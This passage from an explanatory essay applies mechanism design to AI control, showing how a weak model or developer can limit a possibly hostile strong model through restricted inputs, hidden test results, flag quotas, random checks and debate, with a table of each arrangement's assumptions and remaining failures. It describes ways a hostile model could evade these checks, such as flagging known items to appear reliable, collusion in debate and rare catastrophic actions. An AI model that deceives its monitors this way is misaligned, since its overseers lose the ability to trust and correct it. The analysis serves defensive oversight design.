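A developer can also limit the strong model's influence by choosing what information it receives. Fudenberg and Liang propose giving the AI only attributes that single out rare groups, so that a hostile AI can cause needless treatment only within those groups. Other patients are protected because the overall share who need treatment is known. If 30% of patients need treatment and 10% have the attribute, the AI could get the other 90% treated only by claiming that at least half of them need it. That would be at least 45% of all patients, which contradicts the known 30%.

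The size of the group matters more when the need for treatment is less predictable. In the earlier medical example, 40% of patients need treatment and 40% have the attribute. If correct treatment is worth 1 and needless treatment is worth −1, a hostile AI can lower the payoff to −0.6, and an aligned AI can raise it to at most 0.4. If slightly less than 20% of patients have the attribute, the worst case is about −0.2 and the best about 0.2, so the possible loss falls by two-thirds and the possible gain by half. The AI can no longer direct treatment to the larger group, because the 40% of patients who need treatment couldn't make up half of it.

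The decision-maker does even better if they know which way an attribute could be informative. Fudenberg and Liang show that, when at most a third of patients need treatment, a moderately cautious designer should choose attributes that might prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove the opposite. Suppose 30% need treatment and the AI is as likely to be hostile as aligned. If nothing limits how informative the attributes can be, using the AI has no expected benefit. With the best one-sided attribute, the AI can single out about 16% of patients. The benefit is then 0.16 at best and −0.11 at worst, because even a badly chosen group will include some patients who need treatment. But the designer must know this limit on the attribute without relying on the AI.

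In code review, a developer could apply the same idea by asking the strong model about only a small class of changes that the weak model would otherwise block. An adversary could then get at most that class approved, but the developer would give up any help with the remaining changes.

The weak model's own findings should also be hidden from the strong model. Dworczak and Smolin's result that the receiver should keep its information private applies to quotas too. Suppose a batch contains five harmful changes, and the weak model's tests have caught three of them. A hostile model that had seen the test results could flag those three and two sound changes, and so appear reliable while the other two harmful changes went through. Without the results, it has only a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right three. If it fails to flag one of them, the weak model has evidence against the strong model without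 running any more tests.

### What each arrangement needs

A developer can combine many of these arrangements. For example, it could let the strong model act within a narrow range, have the weak model check a random sample of the strong model's work, and keep the results private. The table includes the arrangements from earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Assumption it needs | Failure it leaves open |
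|---|---|---|
| Plain talk | The aims of the two models partly agree, and the weak model knows how they differ | Messages are vague, and often useless for yes-or-no decisions |
| Noisy mediator | The bias is known and moderate, and the strong model cannot bypass the mediator | Most of the detail is still lost |
| Delegation with a cap | The size of the bias is roughly known, and the weak model cannot overrule permitted choices | An adversary chooses the most harmful permitted action |
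| Trust region | The developer has a good estimate of α | An adversary can still cause a rare catastrophe |
| Approval by a monitor | The monitor can tell how biased the strong model is | The monitor cannot correct a model that it approves |
| Permission sets chosen by a monitor | The monitor's own bias is small | The monitor sets limits that suit its own aims |
| Rewards designed by a monitor | The strong model responds to rewards as intended | The monitor's bias affects every action |
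| Quota of flags | The share of harmful items is known | The strong model can flag the wrong items on purpose |
| Restricted inputs | Reliable overall statistics exist | An aligned model can help with fewer cases |
| Random checks | A caught lie costs the strong model more than it hoped to gain | One successful attack may be worth any penalty |
| Proof | The formal statement covers every harm that matters | Harms outside the statement go unnoticed |
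| Debate | At least one side argues for the truth, and the judge can check its points | The two models collude, or neither can find the flaw |
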